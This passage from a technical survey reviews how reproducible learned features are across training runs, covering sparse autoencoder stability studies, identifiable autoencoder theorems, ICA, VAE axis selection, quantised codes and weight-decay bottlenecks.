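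The bottlenecks in earlier sections were parts of the network under study. An SAE is a bottleneck that a researcher adds after the network is trained, and the network computes its outputs without it. Two SAEs with different starting weights can be trained on the same activations from the same network. If they learn different features, the difference comes from the SAEs and is not evidence that two networks would differ. It does limit how well SAEs can be used to compare two networks, because some of the disagreement between the SAEs' features would have appeared even with a single network.

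### Two autoencoders on one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They matched the features of each pair twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

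SAEs with 32,768 features on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so the low shares are not just a result of where the cut-off was set.

With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell as more SAEs were compared, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

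Some of the unmatched features seem to have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested whether the explanation predicted where the feature was active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation was right 86.5 per cent of the time, yet its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a good explanation does not show that another run would find the same feature. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

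### Why the published figures differ so much

Other studies report far more agreement. Paulo and Belrose say that Leask and colleagues (2025) and Braun and colleagues (2024, not the group that studied linear networks) found that two SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90 per cent of their features. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that a feature in one GPT-2 SAE had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the others. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found agreement ranging from 54.5 to 91.8 per cent on a single network, Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a text into one vector.

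| Study | Network | Features per SAE | Cosine above 0.7 required for | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | decoder | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | decoder | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | decoder | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
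| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |

The figure from Song and colleagues does not belong in the last column, because PW-MCC is an average similarity, not a share of matched features. With a cut-off of 0.7, an average of 0.80 could mean 100 per cent agreement, if every feature has a partner with a similarity of 0.80, or 33 per cent, if a third of the features have perfect partners and the rest have partners just below 0.7.

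The cosine cut-off of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features counted as shared may have only half of their squared length in common. But in hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never come that close by chance.

Allowing several features to have the same partner makes hardly any difference. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same proportion of features when they paired each one with its nearest neighbour, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching agreed on nearly all the matched features. Requiring the encoder rows to match as well is a stricter test, which may explain part of the gap between 54.5 and 42 per cent at the same width.

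The share of matching features that Peng and colleagues measured fell as the SAEs got wider, but the number of matching features rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. Their theory predicts this pattern. They assume that activations are sparse combinations of fixed features, some much more common than others. Under this assumption, they prove that an SAE with m features, trained at the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible loss, recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all features after the m most common ones. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to √m. Making the SAE four times as wide then doubles the number of guaranteed features and halves their share.

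The guarantee is far too weak to predict the actual counts, since √32,768 is only about 181, but other measurements fit the idea. In their SAE of width 4,096, 72.6 per cent of features had a match in every larger SAE up to width 131,072, and at the larger widths common features persisted much more often than rare ones. However, the seed comparison changed k as well as width, with k = 64 for the SAEs of width 32,768 and k = 32 for the two smaller sizes. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls with both width and k, so part of the drop to 54.5 per cent may be due to k.

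Widening a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can either increase or reduce agreement between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened SAEs on layer 4 of GPT-2 from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of features that recurred in almost no other run fell from 22 to 9 per cent. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised that share from 6 to 47 per cent.

A synthetic test suggests why widening an SAE can either raise or lower agreement between runs. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with a mean similarity of 0.95, but agreed with each other at only 0.77 because runs used their surplus features differently. When the data had 800 true features and the SAEs had only 80, agreement fell to 0.60. Widening an SAE may therefore raise agreement until it has enough features and lower it afterwards, but nobody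 knows where that point lies for a real network.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. One kind, JumpReLU, sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent.

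| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version is much more stable than TopK, which helps explain the early reports of over 90 per cent, which came from smaller ReLU SAEs. At a similar sparsity, it reconstructs the activations less well. At about the same reconstruction quality (85.6 against 86.2 per cent), it still has far fewer unstable features than TopK, but it needs almost three times as many active features.

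Song and colleagues found the opposite on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the true features with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. Two unrelated dictionaries in 8 dimensions would score above 0.5, so the ReLU SAEs recovered very little. But the TopK SAEs were given the correct number of active features, and the feature strengths were Gaussian, so half of them were negative. A ReLU code can't be negative, so it would need a second dictionary column for each feature to represent those cases. This test is therefore a poor guide to which type of SAE is more stable on a real network.

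Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can agree in principle. Their argument requires the encoder to recover any k-sparse code from the activations the decoder produces from it, which implies the spark condition. It also requires nearly perfect reconstruction on data that contain enough combinations of features. One can check the encoder and the reconstruction error on a real network, but not whether the data contain the required combinations. Song and colleagues therefore treat the 0.80 on real activations as an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theorem.

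**Data and initialisation.** Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, trained their SAEs on identical data, so their figures exclude any disagreement that different data would add. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five collections of text, some of which overlapped, pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. The principal components of the same collections mostly did not match.

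A shared random seed can also create agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect this is why another group was able to match features between the SAEs of adjacent layers. A shared seed may also have raised the decoder similarities in McCann's comparison of Pythia runs.

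### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. The average recurrence rate was 75 per cent, but few features were close to it. About half recurred in nearly every run, and 8 to 10 per cent in almost none. The share of unstable features fell with longer training at first, but levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

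The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable features. Many unstable features respond to the surface form of words, such as a capital letter or the substring "Tro" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. In a test of 100 features, GPT-5 classified them as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

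Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by zeroing N random stable features and, separately, 4N unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance. When they put the reconstruction back into GPT-2, removing the unstable features also raised next-token loss much less than removing the stable ones did.

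On this evidence, most of the features that are active most often in an SAE would also appear in another run. However, frequency does not reliably predict whether an individual feature will recur. In the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, a significant number of unmatched features were active more often than the average feature that recurred in every run.

Researchers can also collect stable features deliberately. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Low instability at the start was expected because they had selected recurring features, but some features became less reproducible again during training, which suggests that features specific to one run help with reconstruction.

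### Different features in a shared subspace

An unstable feature may be missing from another SAE, or the other SAE may describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They measured the effective rank of each set of decoder columns. To calculate it, they scaled the set's singular values to sum to 1 and took the exponential of their entropy. A set that uses n directions equally has an effective rank of n. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was 59 to 65 per cent of the stream's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80 to 81 per cent for stable ones.

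The leading directions of one run's unstable features also closely approximated the unstable features of other runs. This result is modest on its own, because an effective rank of 59 per cent still means about 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size contains 59 per cent of the squared length of an average vector.

A classifier gives better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable features from their decoder columns in one SAE, then applied it to another. It worked about as well on the second SAE as on the first, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 0.73. Labelling every feature unstable would have scored about 0.2. The unstable features of different runs therefore lie in a common region, though few of them match individually.

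A synthetic experiment tested whether low rank alone can prevent SAEs from recovering the same features across seeds. In a 32-dimensional space, 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of 8 features, all with strength 1. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. Features from the plane recurred in only about 25 per cent of runs and matched the true features poorly, although the subspaces learned for them were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

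This resembles the case of three features in one plane, where only the plane is identifiable. But if the runs had differed only in their choice of axes within the plane, many more features would have matched. With four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 and passes a cut-off of 0.7. A recurrence of 25 per cent means that the runs either placed very few features in the plane or mixed them with directions outside it.

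The data also still contained the 20 features. Because all strengths were 1, each feature contributed a single point in the plane instead of a line. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the original features by correcting the reconstructions for their errors and clustering the results. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the number of features in advance, but it shows that the SAEs missed recoverable structure. In a real network, some instability may likewise come from the limits of SAE training rather than ambiguity in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that low rank causes every unstable feature.

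### An autoencoder designed to be identifiable

All the measures so far compare decoder columns, but two SAEs with the same columns can still use them differently. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can give the same reconstructions with different active features. Suppose k = 2 and the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first column plus 3 times the second, but also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth.

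The dictionary in the proof is extreme, because all its columns lie in a space of only k dimensions. But the problem also occurs in practice. On Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs with 4,096 features and k = 40 had a mean column similarity of 0.81, close to the figure from Song and colleagues. For a given input, the overlap between their sets of active features (intersection size divided by union size) averaged only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared features out of 40.

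Nelson and colleagues propose an identifiable SAE (iSAE) with two changes. It keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, a rule called AbsTopK, so that codes can be negative and one column can represent a direction with either sign. The iSAE also has a penalty that pushes columns used together towards right angles. For a set S of such columns, the penalty is

(1/|S|) Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ),

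where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different columns in S. It would make the four-column dictionary above expensive. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoding step with five, each of which corrects the code from the previous step.

A theorem about two SAEs with small reconstruction errors motivates the penalty. It assumes that the columns active on any two inputs together nearly preserve the length of the codes, and that the features occur in enough combinations with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, the two SAEs have nearly the same columns and codes, up to order and sign, and the remaining difference goes to zero with the reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues later checked the proof by computer, found that their original assumption about variation was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one. The theorem gives little information about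 the size of the difference at realistic errors. On Pythia, the squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations of length 1, which is far from zero.

| Type of SAE | Synthetic: column similarity | Synthetic: overlap of active features | Pythia-160M: column similarity | Pythia-160M: overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
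| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data with independent random features, the full method, iSAE-ME, makes separate runs almost identical. Half the feature strengths in these data are negative, which puts ordinary TopK at a disadvantage. On Pythia, the whole gain comes from allowing negative codes. Adding the penalty lowers both scores, and adding the better encoder takes them below those of an ordinary TopK SAE. iSAE-ME still has the smallest reconstruction error of the four methods, and its codes differ less in size between runs than those of TopK. On the image model DINOv2, however, the penalty raises the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

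The penalty may improve the dictionary in a way the SAE's encoder does not use. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes for Pythia with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. They attribute most of the remaining instability to optimisation, because a more expressive encoder reconstructed the activations better but was less consistent between runs.

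### Features in different networks

Researchers can't use cosine similarity to compare the SAEs of two networks directly, because separately trained residual streams have different orientations and sometimes different widths. Instead, they usually run both networks on the same text and correlate the activations of their SAE features.

Peng and colleagues compared SAE features from Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Each SAE had 131,072 features. They found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7 and 27,000 with at least 0.5. The matches include features for narrow subjects such as trade tariffs, half-angle identities in trigonometry, and plants of the milkvetch genus.

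Those pairs make up only 8 and 21 per cent of the features in the two SAEs, but the networks may have more in common than that. At 32,768 features, the largest width in the seed comparison, nearly half of the features differed between two SAEs trained on gemini-embedding-2 alone. Without a correlation-based seed comparison at 131,072 features, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the networks rather than from the choice of seed.

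Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Towards Universality* (Junxuan Wang et al., ICLR 2025), which identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures.

Some features might match even if neither network had learned anything. A transformer with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so an SAE trained on those vectors can find a feature for a particular word. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers and found that automatic methods could still plausibly explain the features. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

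Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than explanation scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of similarity cut-offs, and most features were unstable. The many stable features in the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on what it learned, because the architecture, text and SAE method were the same in both cases. This experiment doesn't show how many features two networks share, since it compared SAEs on one random network at a time. Two random networks given the same text could still have correlated features for common words, so the number of matches between trained networks should be compared with the number between random ones.

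## Narrow codes between nonlinear encoders and decoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations as a weighted sum of the columns of a single matrix, so its decoder can undo only a linear map. An ordinary nonlinear autoencoder is more flexible, because its encoder f and decoder g each have several nonlinear layers, with a short code f(x) between them. Its reconstruction error depends only on the combined function g(f(x)).

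Let T be any invertible map of the code space. Replacing the encoder f with T∘f and the decoder g with g∘T⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. In a linear low-rank bottleneck, T had to be a matrix, because the layers on either side of the code could only multiply by a matrix. Here T can also be nonlinear, provided that the encoder and decoder have enough capacity to represent T∘f and g∘T⁻¹.

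For example, suppose a code has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Let T rotate each point at distance r from the origin by r² radians about the origin. A point at distance 1 turns by 57 degrees and a point at distance 2 by 229 degrees. The rotation does not change r, so the decoder can compute the angle and reverse the rotation. The distribution also stays the same, because the Gaussian density depends only on r. Two runs whose codes differ by T therefore have the same reconstructions and the same code statistics. But predicting one code linearly from the other gives an R² of only 0.04, and their linear CKA is also 0.04.

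The number of dimensions is harder to change, because no continuous invertible map turns a two-dimensional region into a line. This limit still depends on the encoder and decoder being reasonably smooth. An encoder can assign each example in any finite training set its own single number, and a decoder that varies sharply enough can recover each example from that number.

### Independent coordinates are not enough

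One remedy is to require the code's coordinates to be independent. This works for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, as in independent component analysis (ICA). Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that it fails when the mixture can be any smooth invertible function, because many different sets of independent coordinates can then be constructed from the same data.

Any two observed variables x₁ and x₂ with a continuous joint distribution can be transformed into two independent variables. The first, y₁, is the percentile of x₁ in the data, and the second, y₂, is the percentile of x₂ among inputs with the same x₁. Because y₂ is uniform for every value of x₁, it is independent of y₁. If x₁ is the sum of two sources, y₁ depends on both of them. Starting with x₂ instead usually gives a different independent pair. The argument assumes that only the distribution of the observations is available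 and that nothing restricts the unmixing function.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a related impossibility result. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate responds to a single factor behind the data, such as an object's colour. They prove that for any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve this distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. With a suitably altered generator, the new factors produce exactly the same data. A code that separates one set of factors must mix the other, and no method can determine from the data alone which set is the true one.

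One such map for two uniform factors converts each to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts the results back to uniform variables. It sends the point (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.18). Linear ICA can separate uniform factors mixed only by a rotation, but it cannot detect the mixing from this map because the new variables are also uniform and independent.

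The theorem allows any generator. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure the theorem doesn't account for, and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than to mixtures of them.

The theorem rules out only structural identifiability. Runs could still learn the same wrong factors, but experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that they often learn different ones. The team trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which add random noise to the code, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 seeds, and scored how well the coordinates of each code corresponded to known factors. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent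 came from the seed. Two runs with the same code up to order and scale should have nearly the same score, so many runs with identical settings must have learned different codes. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the higher-scoring runs.

### Nonlinearity before and after the code

A nonlinear decoder adds freedom because an autoencoder's code layer usually has no activation function, and the nonlinear layers after it can first compute T⁻¹. A ReLU layer removes rotational freedom because the matrix applied to its output can't restore what the ReLU has erased.

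A real decoder has a fixed size, and weight decay penalizes complicated maps, so training favors some choices of T over others. But runs will agree only if something limits T much more tightly.

### Decoders that nearly preserve distances

The twist in the Gaussian example stretches some directions by a factor of 2.4 at distance 1 from the origin and 8.1 at distance 2. If one run's decoder preserves distances, the other run's decoder can't, because it has to include T⁻¹. Requiring both decoders to preserve distances would therefore rule out the twist.

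Nelson and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in the paper that distinguished statistical from structural identifiability. They assume that each decoder stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby codes by a factor of at most 1 + L. The decoders must also be smooth and never send two different codes to the same output, and the codes must fill a convex region. Any two optimal runs must compute the same function from input to output, but they need not reconstruct the input perfectly.

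Because g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)) in two such runs, the map g′⁻¹∘g takes the first run's code to the second's. Each decoder contributes a factor of at most 1 + L, so this map changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². The straight line between any two codes stays inside the convex region, which extends the bound from nearby codes to distant ones. In a region of diameter Δ, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. A theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001) then guarantees that the map lies close to one that preserves distances exactly, and on a convex region such a map is a rigid motion: a rotation or reflection plus a shift. The two codes agree after a rigid motion to within

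ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c_D depends only on the number D of code dimensions.

This bound is very weak at realistic values of L. In three dimensions, c_D is about 18.8, so ε exceeds the diameter of the region once L is above 0.0014. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the diameter, the decoder would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014 per cent. Actual errors may be far smaller than the bound, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular level of agreement.

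If codes match only up to a rigid motion, their individual coordinates are still arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues remove the rotation by applying linear ICA to the code. If two codes agree to within ε after a linear map, then after ICA they agree to within Kε + K′ε², up to the order and signs of the coordinates. The constants K and K′ are large if some directions of the code have very little variance or if ICA's objective is nearly flat around its optimum. For a Gaussian code the objective is flat everywhere, so the theorem does not apply. The coordinates need not be independent, as long as ICA has a clear optimum.

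A further theorem gives structural identifiability. It assumes that independent, non-Gaussian factors generated the data through a map that itself nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. After ICA, the code then nearly equals the factors, up to order and sign. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows generators that distort distances. A white square sliding across a black background meets the condition, because each step changes the same number of pixels. Changing the square's size distorts distances more, because a large square changes more pixels per step than a small one. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, the distortion bound is a factor of 2, or L = 1, which is far too large for the error formula to be useful.

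### Testing the theorem

Nelson and colleagues tested the effect of L on autoencoders with two-dimensional codes, trained on images of handwritten digits. They forced the weight matrices to be orthogonal, so that only the activation function could distort distances. The activation function was a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a number α instead of setting them to zero. With three layers, the decoder's distortion factor is at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5.

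They trained ten pairs at each of six values of α, discarded 11 of the 60 pairs for poor convergence and aligned each remaining pair with a rigid motion. As the measured distortion approached 1, the alignment error fell towards zero, roughly as the formula predicts. But at α = 1 the autoencoder is linear with orthogonal weights, and linear theory already implies that only a rotation remains undetermined. Part of the trend is therefore a gradual return to the linear case. The autoencoders that preserved distances best also reconstructed the digits less well.

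They then compared pairs of existing models, including masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table gives the average distance between matched representations after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

| Pair of models | Reordering and signs | ICA | Rigid motion and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
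| Pythia-160M, last hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers, last hidden layer | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA processes each model separately, yet it closed 25 to 59 per cent of the gap between reordering and the best rigid motion. This is real progress towards matching coordinates, but most of the gap remained for three of the four pairs. Without a score for unrelated representations, it is also hard to judge how small an error of 0.1 is.

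Nelson and colleagues count the masked autoencoders as a success for their theory because they aligned well after a rigid motion. But allowing any linear map reduced the error by two thirds in one pair and by more than half in the other. Some of this gain may be overfitting, since a linear map has more free parameters and was scored on the same data used to fit it. The rest of the gain suggests that one code is stretched relative to the other by different amounts in different directions, which would not happen if the decoders nearly preserved distances.

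In another experiment, they applied ICA to a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They then trained a classifier based on decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, to recognise cells in which researchers had altered a gene. For all six genes, the classifier did better with the ICA axes than after a random rotation. For MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.705 with ICA and 0.679 with the random rotation. The ICA axes are therefore useful in that model, but the experiment did not compare separate runs.

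Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the distance condition is hard to test. L depends on the worst distortion at any code and in any direction, so sampling can only give a lower bound on it. On the digit images, they measured distortion in ten random directions at each of 1,000 codes. Ten directions are enough for a two-dimensional code, but in 768 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given direction, so ten would probably miss a single badly stretched one.

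So the evidence that ordinary networks meet the condition is indirect. Weight decay, residual connections and some forms of normalisation are known to keep a layer's stretching factors near 1. But if those factors range from 0.9 to 1.1, the paper's conversion gives L = 0.22, more than 100 times the value at which the three-dimensional bound stops being useful.

The theorem assumes that the models' outputs agree exactly, but the final representations of two language models with equal predictions agree only up to a linear map. If that map stretches some directions, it also distorts the map between earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to language models without changing it, but the error formula does not include this stretching.

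### Why variational autoencoders favour certain axes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits T by adding noise. For each input, the encoder produces the mean and variance σⱼ² of a Gaussian for every coordinate j of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from these Gaussians. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the distance between this distribution and a standard Gaussian, which stops the encoder from shrinking the noise to zero. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a constant β.

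Standard VAEs add independent noise to each coordinate of the code, so the noise's covariance matrix is diagonal. The noise can therefore be small in one direction and large in another only if those directions lie along the code's axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that if the noise could have any covariance, rotating the code would not change the loss.

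Suppose the decoder is a matrix with columns c₁, …, c_d. The noise adds Σ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² to the reconstruction error, while the penalty in effect fixes the product of the variances. Under that constraint, the added error is smallest when all the terms are equal, and this minimum depends only on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the box the columns span. The product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only if the columns are perpendicular. The loss is therefore lowest when the code's axes produce perpendicular changes in the output.

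In an example from the paper, the columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3. If the product of the variances is 1, the lowest noise cost is 2√(50 · 3) = 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the cost to 52.4. The best rotation makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the cost to 23.2.

This mechanism selects axes by how strongly they affect the output, as PCA does, rather than by whether they are independent, so it can't separate two directions that affect the output equally. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues apply the argument to the decoder's derivative at each data point. Their proof lets the rotation and the noise vary freely from point to point, so it does not show that a single network can satisfy the condition everywhere. The proof also assumes that every coordinate is either precise or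 unused by the decoder. In their experiments, a loss simplified using this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the actual loss for at least 90 per cent of training.

To test the explanation, they trained a β-VAE whose noise could have any covariance. The table compares it with the standard version on dSprites, a set of simple shapes, and on two artificial datasets with two factors each. The misalignment score measures how far the code's axes are from the decoder's local principal directions, and is 0 for perfect alignment. The disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1.

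| Dataset | Misalignment, diagonal noise | Misalignment, any covariance | Disentanglement, diagonal noise | Disentanglement, any covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Linear mixture | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear mixture | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The control changes only the form of the noise and its penalty, so it is strong evidence that the diagonal covariance aligns the axes. But the effect can be weak. On handwritten digits, misalignment was 1.59 for a standard VAE, 1.93 for a VAE whose noise could have any covariance, and 2.11 for a random decoder. Locatello and colleagues also used diagonal noise in all their models, yet the scores depended heavily on the random seed. Diagonal noise therefore favours some codes but does not determine a unique one.

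### Codes with a few allowed values

Quantised codes restrict each coordinate to a short list of values. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu and colleagues (2023) give each coordinate its own learned list. If two coordinates can each take four evenly spaced values, the possible codes form a 4 × 4 grid, and a 45-degree rotation moves most of the points off the grid.

The grid rules out most rotations, but a flexible decoder can still undo any relabelling of its 16 points. Of about 21 trillion relabellings, only 1,152 keep the two coordinates separate. These reorder the values of each coordinate and may also swap the two. Quantisation therefore has to be combined with something that favours simple decoders, such as strong weight decay, which tends to give similar inputs neighbouring codes.

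Nelson and colleagues compare their results with those of Hsu and colleagues on four image datasets with known factors. The table shows modularity, which is 1 when each coordinate of the code depends on only one factor. The VQ-VAE, an older method, quantises vectors instead of single coordinates.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
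| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Quantised coordinates | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Quantised coordinates did best on three of the datasets. Adding weight decay to the VQ-VAE improved its score on all four, which fits the argument that the allowed values alone are not enough. ICA helped the plain autoencoder much more on the three rendered datasets than on MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a robot arm and where it barely helped. Nelson and colleagues' claim that their combination of a plain autoencoder and ICA is state of the art holds only if one excludes the quantised models.

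These scores are also best cases, because the researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings. They measure agreement with the factors, not agreement between runs. Even if two runs both captured every factor and had a modularity of 1, meaning each coordinate depended on one factor, they could still order the coordinates differently, repeat some of them or represent the same factor value with different numbers.

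### Bottlenecks that weight decay creates

Weight decay can produce a narrow code even when every layer is wide. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) analyzes the smallest sum of squared weights with which a deep ReLU network can represent a given function. Passing k dimensions unchanged through a layer requires a matrix with k singular values of 1, whose squared weights sum to k. Over n layers, the total is about nk plus a term that depends on how steep and curved the function is. Weight decay therefore penalizes each additional dimension more in deeper networks.

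For a linear network with n layers, the minimum sum of squared weights is exactly n Σ sᵢ^(2/n), where the sᵢ are the nonzero singular values of the overall matrix. Suppose two matrices both fit the training data, one with nonzero singular values 4 and 1 and the other with only one nonzero singular value, 100. With 5 layers, the minimums are 13.7 and 31.5, so weight decay favours the rank-two matrix. With 20 layers, they are 43.0 and 31.7, so it favours the rank-one matrix despite its much larger singular value.

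Bottleneck rank extends the rank of a linear map to nonlinear functions. It is the smallest k for which the function can be written as a continuous, piecewise linear map into k dimensions followed by another one out of them. It can be larger than the number of dimensions seen locally. For example, a network that copies points on a circle to its output has bottleneck rank 2, even though each short piece of the circle looks like a line and so has tangent dimension 1. One dimension is too few because any continuous map from the whole circle to a line sends two different points to the same place, and the network could not then tell them apart.

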